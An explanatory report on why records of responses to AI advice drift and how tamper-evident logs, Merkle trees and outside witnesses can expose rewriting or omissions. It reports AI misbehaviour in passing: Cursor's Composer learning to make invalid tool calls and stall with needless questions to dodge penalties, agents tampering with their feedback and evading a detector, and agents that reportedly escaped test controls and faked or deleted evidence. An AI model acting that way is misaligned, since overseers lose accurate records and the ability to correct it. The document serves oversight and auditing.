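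Models differ widely in what they keep when they write up their own work. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, gave coding agents a programming task with three rules against cheating, then checked which rules the agents kept in their progress summaries. On average, GPT-5.3-Codex dropped 2.73 of the three rules per summary, GPT-5.4 dropped 1.76 and Claude Opus 4.6 dropped 0.51. An office that moved from one of these models to another would probably get a different kind of record, even if its staff behaved as before. The figures come from coding tasks, though, and an office can't infer from them whether changes in advice and recording tend to offset each other.

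Improving the recorder can also mislead the manager. Suppose an update in July fixes the classification, so that *k* falls from 0.25 to 0 while true acceptance stays at 60 per cent. The recorded acceptance rate drops from 70 to 60 per cent, and the manager may blame the new version for a decline that happened months earlier.

### People who stop checking

Acceptance can also stay level because people check less. Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated advice without enough scrutiny. Let *c* be the share of recommendations that are correct, and suppose that caseworkers accept all of those plus a share *m* of the wrong ones. Then

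*a* = *c* + (1 − *c*)*m*

This equation has the same form as the first, with the caseworkers' inattention in place of the system's misrecording. If *c* falls from 0.70 to 0.60 while *m* rises from 0 to 0.25, staff actually accept 700 recommendations, so every entry is true, and all 20 letters match their drafts. To find the problem, somebody has to judge the advice itself, for example by checking whether the rule it cites is still in force.

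*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) reports a loop of this kind in experiments with 1,401 participants. Interacting with biased AI systems made people's own judgements more biased, significantly more so than interacting with other people did. Glickman and Sharot attribute the difference partly to AI systems amplifying bias and partly to how people perceive these systems. Participants were often unaware of the influence, so an office would learn little by asking caseworkers whether they still check carefully. The experiments did not involve office casework, and the size of the effect there is unknown.

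An update that made the advising system more flattering could also raise acceptance of its advice without improving the advice. *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* summarises a 2026 study in *Science* by Cheng and colleagues, who found that flattering responses were common among leading AI models and increased users' trust and dependence.

### Summaries made from summaries

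Offices often build quarterly reports from monthly ones and annual reports from quarterly ones. AI agents do something similar during long jobs. When a conversation nears the model's length limit, the harness has the model summarise it, discards the original and continues from the summary. This process is called compaction. At the next compaction, the model summarises a text that already contains the previous summary.

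Zahn and Chana (2026), in *Facts as First-Class Objects*, planted 20 unusual instructions in a simulated project conversation, such as a limit of seven retries instead of the usual three. Of these instructions, 91 per cent survived one round of summarising, 62 per cent survived two, and 46 per cent survived three. The model kept working with full confidence, using common defaults in place of the instructions it had lost. In a separate test of 2,000 facts, it answered that it did not know the facts that a summary had dropped, and it invented none. But a manager will not ask about an instruction unless they suspect that the system has lost it.

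Salle and colleagues found a similar loss in longer runs. Of the three rules, the agents' summaries omitted an average of 0.92 after the first compaction, 1.93 after the tenth and 2.65 after the thirtieth, although the prompt asked for constraints that should persist. Part of this rise may reflect differences between models, because those that compacted most often supplied more of the later summaries. Among the models that compacted regularly, the two with the longest context windows showed little change in task performance when compaction began earlier. A developer who watched only the task scores would not have seen that the rules were disappearing.

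The kind of instruction also matters. In 44 real coding sessions, Salle and colleagues found that summaries dropped 6 per cent of users' instructions about what to build, but 36 per cent of those about how to work and 37 per cent of those about what to leave alone. An agent can often recover what it was building from its files, but an instruction about method may exist only in the conversation. If the example office tells the advising system only in conversation to log a closed window as a refusal, compaction may remove that instruction about method, and *k* can then rise without any update.

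Rewriting a record can also change the meaning of the information it keeps. In *Memory Is a Derivation*, Liu and Zhao (2026) studied notes that AI agents keep about past conversations and rewrite over time. In one case, the history recorded that a woman hoped to found a sports academy, but the note recorded that she was building it. The share of notes that misstated whether something was planned, uncertain or done rose from 15.8 per cent in the first round to 78.1 per cent in the fourth with a Gemma model, and from 12 to 92.6 per cent with a Qwen model. Liu and Zhao call these trends descriptive because other conditions also varied between rounds. In a monthly report, the same kind of error would turn "staff would accept shorter drafts" into "staff accept the shorter drafts".

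*LLM as a Broken Telephone* (Mohamed, Geng and colleagues, 2025) reports an older test in which small open models translated texts into another language and back 100 times. A news story about a lorry driver fined after his load wrote off a £50,000 car became one about a small car that received $50,000 in compensation. Stricter prompts and less random output reduced the distortion. *Message Distortion in Information Cascades* (2019) reports a similar effect in people, who lost the outcomes and conclusions in particular when they summarised each other's summaries of scientific studies.

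None of these experiments fully separates the effect of rewriting from the difficulty of the material. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) came closer in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*. They chose 19 visual puzzles that GPT-5.4 could solve without notes, gave it the correct solutions and had it write lessons for itself. When it updated the lessons after each puzzle, its accuracy on those same puzzles fell to about 53 per cent by the tenth round. When it wrote the lessons from all the solutions at once, it still solved every puzzle. The solutions were the same in both cases, so the piecemeal rewriting caused the drop. This is a reason for the example office to write the annual report from the year's entries instead of from 12 monthly reports.

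### Records that a model edits

A model may corrupt the log when it rewrites it, for instance to sort or reformat the entries. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, measured this kind of damage with pairs of edits in which the second should exactly undo the first. In one pair, the model split an accounting ledger into separate files by type of expense, then merged them back into one.

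After 20 such edits to documents from 52 professional fields, the three best models had lost or corrupted about a quarter of the content on average. About 80 per cent of the damage came from occasional edits that each lowered the score by at least ten points out of 100, so a short trial could easily miss it. Weaker models mainly deleted material, while the best ones mainly left items in place with the wrong content, so a clerk who counted the rows in a log they had edited might find nothing missing.

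These results probably overstate the risk with the newest models. The score for OpenAI's models rose from 14.7 with GPT-4o to 71.5 with GPT-5.4, released 16 months later, and most of the models handled Python code almost perfectly. Giving the models basic file-editing tools did not help, but an ordinary program can sort a log without retyping it, so an office does not need a language model for that job.

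### Training on the response record

Vendors also use records of acceptance to train the systems that produced the advice. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, describes a model that suggests a programmer's next edit and handles more than 400 million requests a day. Cursor trained it on which suggestions people accepted and rejected, using reinforcement learning, which makes highly rewarded behaviour more likely.

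If training gives the example office's system one point for each recorded acceptance and none otherwise, its average reward is *a* + (1 − *a*)*k*. Raising the true acceptance rate *a* by one percentage point raises the reward by 1 − *k* hundredths of a point, and raising the misrecording rate *k* by the same amount raises it by 1 − *a* hundredths. These gains are 1 and 0.3 in January, and 0.75 and 0.4 in June. Increasing misrecording therefore raises the reward more when the advice is worse, and improving the advice raises it less once misrecording is common.

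This reward can push *k* upwards only if the model under training can influence the entries. The model can do so directly if it classifies the responses, but it can also do so without writing to the log. Cursor originally discarded examples in which Composer had made an invalid tool call, meaning a malformed request to read a file or run a command. Composer learned to make invalid calls to avoid a negative reward. It also learned to put off edits by asking unnecessary questions. Composer did not falsify anything, but it learned to exploit Cursor's discard rule, which kept failures from being penalised. An advising system could similarly learn to produce drafts that caseworkers close without making an entry.

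Cursor argues that real users are harder to fool than a simulated test, and that each attempt to fool them becomes a bug report. This is plausible if engineers look for such attempts and the reward depends on something outside the model's control. Cursor used one such measure, how often users kept the agent's edits. The letters the office sends could serve the same purpose.

### Predictions that change what they predict

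Even with accurate entries, training on responses creates a loop, because the advice influences the responses. Researchers study such loops under the name performative prediction, which *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes as a shift in the data caused by deploying a predictive model. In the cycle set out in *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a model's predictions influence its environment, the environment produces new data, and developers retrain the model on them. The usual measure of error is

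performative risk = E[loss(θ; *z*)], with *z* drawn from *D*(θ)

Here θ stands for the model's settings, *z* for one observation, and *D*(θ) for the data that people produce once that model is in use. Ordinary machine learning assumes that *D* stays the same whatever the model predicts.

The concern is much older than machine learning. *Performative Prediction* (2023) traces it to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who held that a published forecast changes the economy and so invalidates itself. Later scholars replied that a forecaster can in principle find a prediction that comes true after people react to it. In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Perdomo (2025) proved that accurate predictions can always be made efficiently, however they influence the data, but that they are often undesirable.

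Suppose, as an extreme case, that the system displays a predicted acceptance rate beside each type of draft and caseworkers match it, accepting 40 per cent of drafts when it predicts 40 and 90 per cent when it predicts 90. Both predictions are perfectly accurate, but neither shows whether the drafts are any good. Perdomo's result is a proof rather than a test of any current model. The framework also takes the observed data as given, so if the system misrecords responses, it can learn to predict its own errors accurately.

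### Decoupled approval

In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) proposed a way to train a system that can interfere with its own feedback. The system draws two actions independently by the same rule and carries out only one. A supervisor scores the other, called the query, and training uses only that score.

Suppose honest behaviour deserves a score of 0.7 and tampering deserves 0.2, but tampering adds 1 to whatever score the system receives at the time. Under ordinary training, tampering scores 1.2 and honesty 0.7, so the system learns to tamper. Now suppose the system uses decoupled approval and tampers half the time. The query is independent of the action carried out, so tampering adds 0.5 on average to the score for any query. Queries about honest behaviour then average 1.2 and queries about tampering average 0.7, so training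 favours honesty.

The proof follows the same reasoning. Let δ(*q*) be the true approval of query *q*, and let τ be the amount that tampering adds. The observed score is δ(*q*) + τ, and training multiplies it by ∇log π(*q*), the direction in which changing the model makes *q* more likely. Since the query is independent of the tampering,

E[τ ∇log π(*q*)] = E[τ] × E[∇log π(*q*)] = 0

The last factor is always zero on average, so the tampering has no net effect on what the system learns.

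Uesato and colleagues tested the method in a simulated 3D world where agents collected apples. The distance between two movable blocks represented the feedback, so an agent could change its score by pushing a block.

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average task score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
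| Approval of the action carried out | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Rewards that the agent could not alter | 6% | 14.8 |

Agents trained with decoupled approval tampered at the same rate as an agent that had nothing to gain from tampering. Scoring the action carried out was enough to remove most of the tampering, because those agents sought only immediate approval and did not look for blocks to push. The agent with the detector learned to move the blocks a little at a time, and in 46 per cent of episodes it tampered without triggering the detector. Uesato and colleagues suggest that developers could instead use a detector to decide whether to deploy a system. By the same reasoning, the example office should use its sample of 20 letters to judge the system and keep the results out of the system's training.

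The proof assumes that the supervisor's approval is accurate and that tampering raises the score of every query equally. Uesato and colleagues consider the second assumption too strong for many real settings. It fails for what they call self-aggrandizing actions, which raise the score only for queries about the same action. A recorder that favours its own advice does something similar. If it logs edits as acceptances for only one style of draft, that style gains an advantage that does not average out. Uesato and colleagues suspect that the method may still work if such actions are rare, but have not proved it.

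An office would also have to pay people to score drafts that nobody sends, which is harder than recording clicks. In the experiments, a trained network supplied the approval instead of people. *MONA* (2025) cites the 2020 paper and presents another training method that relies on approval, but nobody appears to have published a test of decoupled approval itself on a current language model.

### Freezing the recorder

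If updates can change the advice and the record together, one remedy is to use a frozen recorder, a separate classifier whose model, prompt and rules stay fixed. Updates to the adviser then can't alter the recorder, which rules out one possible cause of a change in the recorded rate.

But *k* depends on both the recorder and what it classifies. Suppose the recorder logs a draft as accepted if the caseworker changed fewer than ten words. When drafts were 400 words long, a typical correction changed 12 words and was logged as an edit. After an update shortens drafts to 100 words, a typical correction changes only five. The recorder now logs these corrections as acceptances, although nobody has changed the recorder.

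*DCRL* (2026) describes a related problem with reward models, which score another model's answers during training. If the reward model stays fixed while the other model changes, its scores can gradually become less reliable. *DCRL* proposes updating the reward model from the improved model. That may suit training, but in an office it would make both models change together again, which freezing one was meant to prevent.

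A safer way to replace a frozen recorder is to run the old and new versions on the same month's responses. If the old version counts 700 acceptances and the new one counts 640, the manager knows that the change of recorder accounts for 60 of any apparent decline. Only outside evidence can show which count is more accurate.

### Replaying reference cases

Reference cases are stored examples with known answers that somebody runs again after each update. For the recorder, each case is a past response that a person has already classified. If *k* has risen from 0 to 0.25, running 11 known non-acceptances gives a 96 per cent chance of at least one error. Detecting a rise to 0.05 with the same confidence takes about 60 of them. The cases should include borderline edits, because a new version is most likely to differ on those.

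The results can also correct the monthly figure. Rearranging the first equation gives

*a* = (*r* − *k*)/(1 − *k*)

With a recorded rate of 0.70 and a *k* of 0.25, true acceptance is 0.45/0.75 = 0.60. If the estimate of *k* comes from 100 cases, true acceptance could be from about 0.55 to 0.64. The correction assumes that the cases resemble the current month's responses. An old set would not reflect the effect of shorter drafts, so the office should keep the original cases for comparison and add new ones regularly.

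To test the advice, the office needs a different set, made up of enquiries with correct answers written by an expert. This set can show that the advice has deteriorated even when caseworkers have stopped noticing. Neither set should enter the system's training data, or the system may learn the answers.

*Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes a selection process that kept choosing a failing program because it relied on an old score. The program had earned a positive score early in a series of automated revisions. It later failed because it kept using a permission that had since been revoked, and its true score was zero. The process still chose it until the hundredth round, although correct programs had existed since the ninth and thirteenth rounds. Retesting the programs led the process to choose a correct one immediately. This single case does not show how often stale scores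 cause such failures.

### Keeping the raw entries

A label such as "accepted" is a summary. The raw entry behind it includes the draft, the caseworker's action and, if the software can see it, the final text. If the office keeps these entries, someone can reclassify January's and June's responses by the same rule and compare the results. *What to Keep, What to Forget* (2026), a survey of methods for compressing AI systems' memory, states the general principle that a system should never irreversibly discard what it cannot easily work out again.

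Experiments support keeping the originals. In several of Zhang and colleagues' tests, agents that only kept records of past attempts did about as well as agents that distilled them into lessons. But stored evidence helps only if somebody uses it. When Salle and colleagues saved each agent's full history to a file before compaction, performance did not improve, and GPT-5.3-Codex's score on one benchmark fell from 0.38 to about 0.24.

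Asking another model to approve each rewritten summary is a weaker safeguard. Liu and Zhao gave three models stored notes along with passages from the earlier conversations, and asked whether the passages supported the notes. The models approved 59 to 90 per cent of the unsupported notes, depending on the model and the method.

Raw entries also can't contain information the software never received. If caseworkers accept drafts and then correct them in another program, reclassifying the entries will reproduce the same false acceptances, so the office still needs the letters to find those corrections.

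### Drift that nobody could find

Some drift is impossible to detect from what remains. *KVMem* (2026) expresses the problem in terms of a summarising process *C* and two different histories, *H*₁ and *H*₂:

*C*(*H*₁) = *C*(*H*₂), although *H*₁ ≠ *H*₂

Suppose staff refused 100 drafts in January because they were too long and 100 in June because they cited a repealed rule. If both reports read "staff refused 100 drafts", nobody can recover the difference from the reports. Liu and Zhao prove a similar point about checkers. If two statements differ only in a detail that an earlier step deleted, any checker that sees only the shortened versions must give them the same score, however capable the model is.

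Most of the drift in the example office can still be detected. The 100 false acceptances in June can't be detected from the recorded rate, but someone could find them by checking the letters. Whether a particular change can still be found depends on what the office has kept.

| What has changed | What could reveal it | What would make it undetectable |
|---|---|---|
| The system logs more edits as acceptances | Drafts and the letters sent | The office deletes either |
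| Staff accept more wrong advice | An expert's review of the cases | The files no longer contain the facts |
| The classification rule has changed | Raw entries, classified again by one rule | Only the labels survive |
| Compaction has removed an instruction | A copy of the original instructions | The only copy was in the conversation |

Retention periods matter as much as the checks. If an office keeps its letters for six years but deletes the AI drafts after 30 days, someone who compares the two at the end of each quarter can check only the third month, because the drafts from the first two have been deleted.

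## What a tamper-evident log proves

Comparing January's entries with June's is useful only if nobody has rewritten January's since. A tamper-evident log lets a reader detect such a change but cannot prevent it, because whoever controls the disk can still alter or delete anything on it.

### Hashes and chains

A cryptographic hash function turns text of any length into a short, fixed-length code. SHA-256, a common choice, produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same text always gives the same code, and changing one letter gives a completely different code. Nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same code.

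In a hash chain, the code for each entry covers both the entry and the previous code. With *x*ᵢ for entry *i*, H for the hash function and ‖ for joining two texts end to end,

*h*ᵢ = H(*h*ᵢ₋₁ ‖ *x*ᵢ)

Suppose the example office's log has four entries. The codes below are invented and shortened to four characters.

| Entry | Original text | Original code | Code after someone edits entry 2 and recomputes the chain |
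|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Draft 101 accepted | 7c1e | 7c1e |
| 2 | Draft 102 refused | b904 | 41ab |
| 3 | Draft 103 edited | 25fa | d86c |
| 4 | Draft 104 accepted | e0d3 | 6f72 |

If someone changes the second entry to "Draft 102 accepted" but doesn't change the codes, a reader who recomputes that entry's code gets 41ab, but the log contains b904. If the forger replaces b904 with 41ab, the second entry passes, but the third fails because its code depends on b904. Correcting the third code makes the fourth entry fail.

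A forger who controls the whole log can recalculate every affected hash, because the calculation uses nothing secret. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a logging system for AI agents that took a median of about 48 microseconds to add an entry to a hash chain. At that speed, a forger could rewrite the office's 1,000 monthly entries in about a twentieth of a second.

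The rewritten chain is consistent, but it ends in 6f72 instead of e0d3. Anyone who kept a copy of e0d3 can see that the log has changed. Such a copy, called a checkpoint, works only if the forger cannot alter it. The office could send one to an outside auditor every evening. One code covers all the entries before it, and the auditor cannot read the entries from it.

A checkpoint does not protect entries written after it. If the office sends one only at the end of the month, the advising system can rewrite any of that month's entries until then.

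Bindschaedler and colleagues tested these protections by tampering with a log of 10,000 entries at ten positions. The hash chain alone exposed nine of the ten edits and nine of the ten deletions. It missed the changes to the final entry because each entry in their design stores the code of the one before it, and no entry follows the last one. They also created ten forks, alternative logs that share a beginning with the original and then diverge. The chain exposed none of the forks because each was internally consistent, but comparison with checkpoints on a public blockchain exposed all ten.

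A tamper-evident log exposes tampering only if someone checks it. *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) points out that an operator who knows nobody will examine a checkpoint can safely tamper with the entries it covers. Random checks are enough if the operator can't predict them. If 20 checkpoints are falsified, an auditor who examines one in ten at random has a 12 per cent chance of missing them all (0.9²⁰). If 50 are falsified, the chance falls to about 0.5 per cent.

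### Timestamps and evolving keys

Cryptographers first linked hashes in this way to date documents. In 1990 Stuart Haber and Scott Stornetta proposed a service that receives the hash of a customer's document and returns a certificate containing the time and a code that depends on earlier certificates. To back-date a document, the service would have to insert its certificate among those that other customers already hold. The service can also print its latest code in a newspaper at regular intervals. Crosby and Wallach explain that a customer can then prove, without the service's help, that a document arrived between the printing of two codes.

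A timestamp shows only that a document existed by a certain time. Brömme (2026) warns in *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* that the recorded event may have happened at a different time. If the advising system writes an entry on 30 March about a click on 3 March, the timestamp shows only that the entry existed by 30 March.

Bruce Schneier and John Kelsey dealt with a different danger, an intruder who takes over the logging computer and rewrites its past. Their scheme, which Xing, Li and colleagues (2026) summarise in *VCT*, combines a hash chain with secret keys that change as the log grows. The computer uses the current key to compute a tag for each entry, then hashes the key to get the next one and erases the old one:

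*k*ᵢ₊₁ = H(*k*ᵢ)

A trusted party elsewhere holds the first key and can recompute all the others. An intruder who breaks in after entry 500 finds key 501 and can forge entries from there on. But hashing can't be reversed, so the intruder can't recover key 500 or forge a tag for entry 500. Cryptographers call this forward integrity. The intruder can still delete entries from the end, and detecting that requires a copy of the log or a later checkpoint kept elsewhere.

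Evolving keys offer the example office little protection from its own advising system, because that system is there from the first entry and could keep a copy of the first key. Crosby and Wallach instead assume that the logger may be dishonest from the start, and rely on outsiders who hold checkpoints and demand proofs.

### Merkle trees

With a hash chain, proving that an old entry belongs to the log means supplying something for every entry between it and the checkpoint. A Merkle tree, named after the cryptographer Ralph Merkle, makes the proof much shorter. The software hashes each entry, then hashes the codes in pairs, then hashes the resulting codes in pairs, until one code, the root, remains. For eight entries the tree looks like this:

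```
                     root
              /                \
         h(1–4)                h(5–8)
        /      \              /      \
    h(1–2)    h(3–4)      h(5–6)    h(7–8)
    /   \     /   \       /   \     /   \
  h(1) h(2) h(3) h(4)   h(5) h(6) h(7) h(8)
```

Suppose a caseworker holds the root and wants to know whether her refusal, entry 3, is in the log. She computes h(3) from the entry itself. The system gives her three other codes: h(4), h(1–2) and h(5–8). She then calculates

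h(3–4) = H(h(3) ‖ h(4))
h(1–4) = H(h(1–2) ‖ h(3–4))
root = H(h(1–4) ‖ h(5–8))

If the result matches the root she holds, her refusal is in the log. This check, called an inclusion proof, does not show her any of her colleagues' entries.

A consistency proof shows that a longer log still contains an earlier one unchanged. Suppose the manager noted the root when the log had six entries, which was H(h(1–4) ‖ h(5–6)). The log now has eight. The system supplies h(1–4), h(5–6) and h(7–8). The manager first checks that h(1–4) and h(5–6) give the old root, then that all three codes give the new one:

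new root = H(h(1–4) ‖ H(h(5–6) ‖ h(7–8)))

If both match, the first six entries are unchanged and the system has only added new ones. *Transparent Logs for Skeptical Clients* (2019) notes that an operator might want to enter something today and remove it tomorrow, or never enter it. A consistency proof exposes the removal, but it cannot show that the operator left something out from the start.

Doubling the number of entries adds one level to the tree, and therefore one code to an inclusion proof. In a log of *n* entries, a proof needs at most log₂ *n* codes, rounded up. The limit is three codes for eight entries, ten for 1,000 and 27 for 80 million.

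Crosby and Wallach built a version of this tree and tested it on a log of 80 million events. Proving that a randomly chosen event was in the log took about 3 kilobytes of data, whereas a hash chain might have needed 800 megabytes. On one processor core, the prototype recorded 1,750 events a second, or 10,500 if other hardware computed the signatures. Their slides also list a rate of more than 8,000 audits a second. At the slower speed, recording the example office's monthly log would take less than a second.

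Their tree can also prove that a search result is complete. Each entry carries a label, such as "refused", and each code above it covers a note recording whether any entry below has that label. An auditor who asks for all the refusals receives them along with the codes for the branches that contain none. If the system hides a logged refusal, the notes and codes will not match the root. The same method could count the labels, so that the root would fix the month's totals of acceptances, edits and refusals.

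Ordinary inclusion proofs don't show that a log operator has returned every matching record. *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) gives the example of an operator who returns ten matching records when there are 20, and all ten pass every check. One remedy is to download the whole log and search it directly. That would take substantial resources for 80 million events, but the example office's 1,000 entries of 500 bytes each make only half a megabyte, so it hardly needs a more sophisticated method.

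### Certificate Transparency and outside witnesses

The best-known Merkle logs protect web browsing. A browser trusts a website because a certificate authority, an organisation that vouches for websites, has signed a certificate for it. A careless or hacked authority can sign a certificate for an impostor. Certificate Transparency, which Ben Laurie, Adam Langley and Emilia Kasper specified in 2013, records certificates in public logs. When a certificate is submitted, the log's operator returns a signed promise to add it within a set time. Website owners can then watch the logs for certificates they never requested.

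The operator of such a log could keep two versions of it. In the example office, the system might keep one log in which a caseworker refused draft 102 and another in which she accepted it, then give her the root of the first and the manager the root of the second. Both could demand inclusion and consistency proofs, and every proof would succeed. They would discover that there are two logs only if they compared roots.

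Readers can pass roots to one another, which computer scientists call gossip, or the operator can publish each root where everyone sees the same one. Outside parties called witnesses can also check that each new root extends the last one they signed before they sign it. Readers then accept a root only if enough witnesses have signed it.

The number of witness signatures readers require affects whether the operator can show them conflicting versions of the log. If readers require signatures from three of five witnesses, any two accepted roots have at least one witness in common, and an honest witness will not sign two conflicting versions. If readers require only two of five, the operator can get one version signed by two witnesses and a conflicting version signed by two others, even if all four are honest.

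Witnesses check the log's consistency and perhaps the time, but they usually can't judge whether an entry is true. In Certificate Transparency, website owners make that judgment because they know which certificates they requested. Caseworkers similarly know something about their own responses, so an inclusion proof is most useful to a caseworker who still remembers refusing the draft.

### Designs for AI agents

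AI agents have already tried to change records of their own conduct. Brömme summarises an investigation into a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's models escaped the controls on an internal security test and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. The investigators documented attempts by the agents to fake, edit or delete evidence in the transcripts. Checkpoints stored outside the agents' reach would not have stopped the attack, but they could have exposed later changes to entries already recorded.

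The logging designs published in 2026 mostly combine hash chains, Merkle trees and signatures in standard ways. They differ more in what they record and where the checkpoints go.

Agent Flight Recorder stores eight kinds of information about each action, including what the agent proposed, what actually ran and what changed. For a human approval, it records who approved the action, what prompt they saw and when they answered. Bindschaedler and colleagues recommend that a system in real use also store a cryptographic signature that ties the approver to that particular action. Otherwise the approval is only text written by the operator's software, and a hash chain protects that text from undetected changes even if the software invented the approval.

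The software groups entries into batches, 100 at a time in the main tests, and prepares a checkpoint for a public blockchain after each batch. Recording an entry took a median of 47.6 microseconds, compared with 20.3 for plain logging, and the entry grew from 272 to 512 bytes. About one entry in 100 took some 30 milliseconds because it closed a batch and the software had to sign the checkpoint, but a caseworker would barely notice that delay.

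Bindschaedler and colleagues project a cost of $2.30 for 1,000 checkpoints, each covering 100 entries. They measured the computing work on a test blockchain but assumed the fees. This batch size suits a busy agent, which might produce 100 entries in under two minutes. The example office would take about three days to fill a batch, leaving up to three days of entries open to rewriting. It should therefore send checkpoints on a fixed schedule instead. At the projected price, a daily checkpoint would cost about seven cents a month.

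The timings come mainly from synthetic workloads. The team also replayed five real coding sessions, with 38 events in all, but these contained no human approvals.

*Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) presents PunkGo, a system that runs on the user's own computer. Its owner can require approval for certain kinds of action. When an agent attempts one, PunkGo logs the request and holds the action until a person answers. If the person approves, PunkGo logs the completed action. If they refuse, it logs the refusal. If the owner has set a time limit and nobody answers in time, PunkGo treats the silence as a refusal. Office software that counts silence as consent would record the same silence as an approval.

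PunkGo took a median of 0.7 to 1.3 milliseconds per action on a desktop computer. Its inclusion proofs grew from four codes at ten entries to 14 at 10,000, as the formula predicts. In one test, Zhang changed the third of five entries directly in the database, and the proof for that entry then failed. But PunkGo doesn't yet send checkpoints anywhere. Someone with full control of the computer can stop it, change the database and rebuild the whole tree. The log also leaves out actions that PunkGo blocked because the agent lacked permission, so an auditor can't count those attempts.

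The system in Racioppi's *Mandato* (2026) exists mostly as a specification. An organisation signs a document that lists what an agent may do and which actions need a person's confirmation. A program between the agent and its tools checks each action against the document and logs the decision. When an action needs confirmation, the person sees it beside the clause that requires it. If somebody later approves a blocked action, the program adds a new entry without changing the old one. An outside authority would timestamp the checkpoints at regular intervals. Racioppi sets targets for speed and completeness but reports no results.

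| | Agent Flight Recorder | PunkGo | Mandato |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record of human approval | Approver, prompt and time | Request, then the result or refusal | Decision and the clause behind it |
| When checkpoints leave the operator | After each batch | Not yet | At regular intervals |
| Personal data | Encrypted outside the chain | Erasure planned | Hashes replace sensitive values |
| Evidence | Tests, mostly on synthetic data | Tests of a working program | Plan for an evaluation |

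None of the tests measured whether a real reviewer's decision reached the log correctly. PunkGo's approval timings, for example, come from eight trials with simulated human responses.

Brömme's proposal, which also comes without an evaluation, would time checkpoints by risk. Routine messages could wait for a periodic batch, while human approvals and policy exceptions might each need an immediate checkpoint. In the example office, a refusal on legal grounds might also need one, since a refusal is the response most likely to be missing from a record that favours its keeper.

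A checkpoint can also go to the person who uses the system. In Xing and colleagues' system, the user and the server both sign a root that covers all of the user's conversations. The user's devices exchange these roots so they can detect a server that shows them different histories. In a prototype, the security data added 0.9 per cent to the storage for a conversation record with 21 kilobytes of text. An office could do the same by having each caseworker's computer sign and keep the roots. The caseworkers' keys would have to be kept out of the advising system's reach, or it could sign on their behalf.

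### Deleting personal data

European data-protection law gives people a right, with exceptions, to have their personal data erased, but removing an entry from a hash chain makes the next entry fail its check. Designers therefore keep the personal text in a separate store and put only its hash in the chain. The office can then delete the text without changing any hash.

*aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) describes a program that decides which actions an AI agent may take and logs each decision. After the retention period, the program clears an entry's encrypted text but keeps the rest, including the decision and a hash of the content, and logs the erasure. The chain still verifies afterwards, and Kodathala's software tests covered this case.

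The hash that remains after a short piece of information is deleted can still reveal it. A century has about 36,500 dates, so anyone who has the plain hash of a date of birth can hash every possible date in a moment and find the match. To prevent this, the software can attach a long random number to the date before hashing it, and delete the number along with the date.

Another way to erase text is to encrypt it and later destroy the key, which also makes any backup copies unreadable. Whether this works for a single entry depends on how the software creates its keys. Agent Flight Recorder derives each entry's key from a batch key, and the batch key from a master secret. Deleting one entry's key doesn't erase the entry, because anyone with the batch key can compute the entry's key again. To erase one person's entry, the operator has to destroy the batch key, make sure nobody can recreate it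 from the master secret, and protect the other entries in some other way.

Crosby and Wallach's labels allow the system to delete whole entries. Suppose the office agrees to keep refusals for six years and everything else for two. The system can delete acceptances and edits more than two years old, keep the codes of the branches that contained them, and use the labels to prove that it deleted no refusals.

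It is less certain whether any of this satisfies the law. Bindschaedler and colleagues note that this depends on the jurisdiction and on whether the remaining data can still be traced to a person. A response record without its text may still show which caseworker responded to which case, and when.

Once the office has deleted a draft, a later check of the chain can show only that the entry marked "accepted" has not changed.

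### False and missing entries

A tamper-evident log protects false entries as well as true ones, so every inclusion proof for the example office's 60 false acceptances will succeed. Zhang acknowledges that PunkGo records what agents claim to have done without checking whether they did it. Such a record can still show who made a claim and when, which is useful in a dispute, but it can't show whether the claim was true, which the manager needs to know.

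Integrity also differs from completeness, which means that every event that should have been recorded was recorded. Bindschaedler and colleagues explicitly exclude completeness from the goals of Agent Flight Recorder, since an action that bypasses the recorder leaves nothing to hash. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) proves that signatures, hash chains and checkpoints on a party's own entries cannot establish completeness. It also cites a test in which a harness's own chain flagged none of 28 planted omissions and fabrications.

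Numbering events can expose some omissions. *HANSARD* (2026), a proposed architecture for multi-agent systems, places recorders at the points through which agents must act and numbers the events on each channel, so that a missing event leaves a gap. The method cannot reveal events on unmonitored channels, and the result depends on when the software assigns the number. If the example office's software numbers each recommendation when it is issued, the 60 closed windows leave 60 numbers without a response, but if it numbers only the responses it records, the log runs from 1 to 940 without a gap.

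## Checking the record against a second writer

Even if the example office's log runs from 1 to 940 without a gap, the system could have issued 1,000 recommendations and logged only 940. Reading the log more carefully or sealing it more securely would not reveal any omissions. To detect them, the office needs a second writer, a party or program outside the advising system that keeps its own record of the same events.

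### Two histories behind one log

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* contains a short proof of why one writer is not enough. It deals with claims about every action of some kind, such as "a person approves every external email", and allows an auditor three verdicts:

- *Contradicted* means that the records establish at least one violation.
- *Supported* means that the records demonstrably cover every relevant action, and that every one of those actions complied.
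- *Undecidable* covers everything else, and the auditor names the record that would have settled the matter.

An auditor's rule is sound if it never returns "supported" for a false claim or "contradicted" for a true one. Suppose two possible histories, *W*₁ and *W*₂, leave the same records *R*:

*R*(*W*₁) = *R*(*W*₂), although the claim is true in *W*₁ and false in *W*₂

The rule takes only the records as input, so it must return the same verdict for both histories. "Supported" would be wrong for *W*₂ and "contradicted" would be wrong for *W*₁, so a sound rule can return only "undecidable".

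If an agent writes the only log of its actions, no sound rule can conclude from that log alone that the agent committed no violations. The log would be exactly the same if the agent had also committed a violation and left it out. This is true even if the agent complied throughout and logged everything. Signatures and hash chains don't help, because an omitted violation changes none of the entries they cover.

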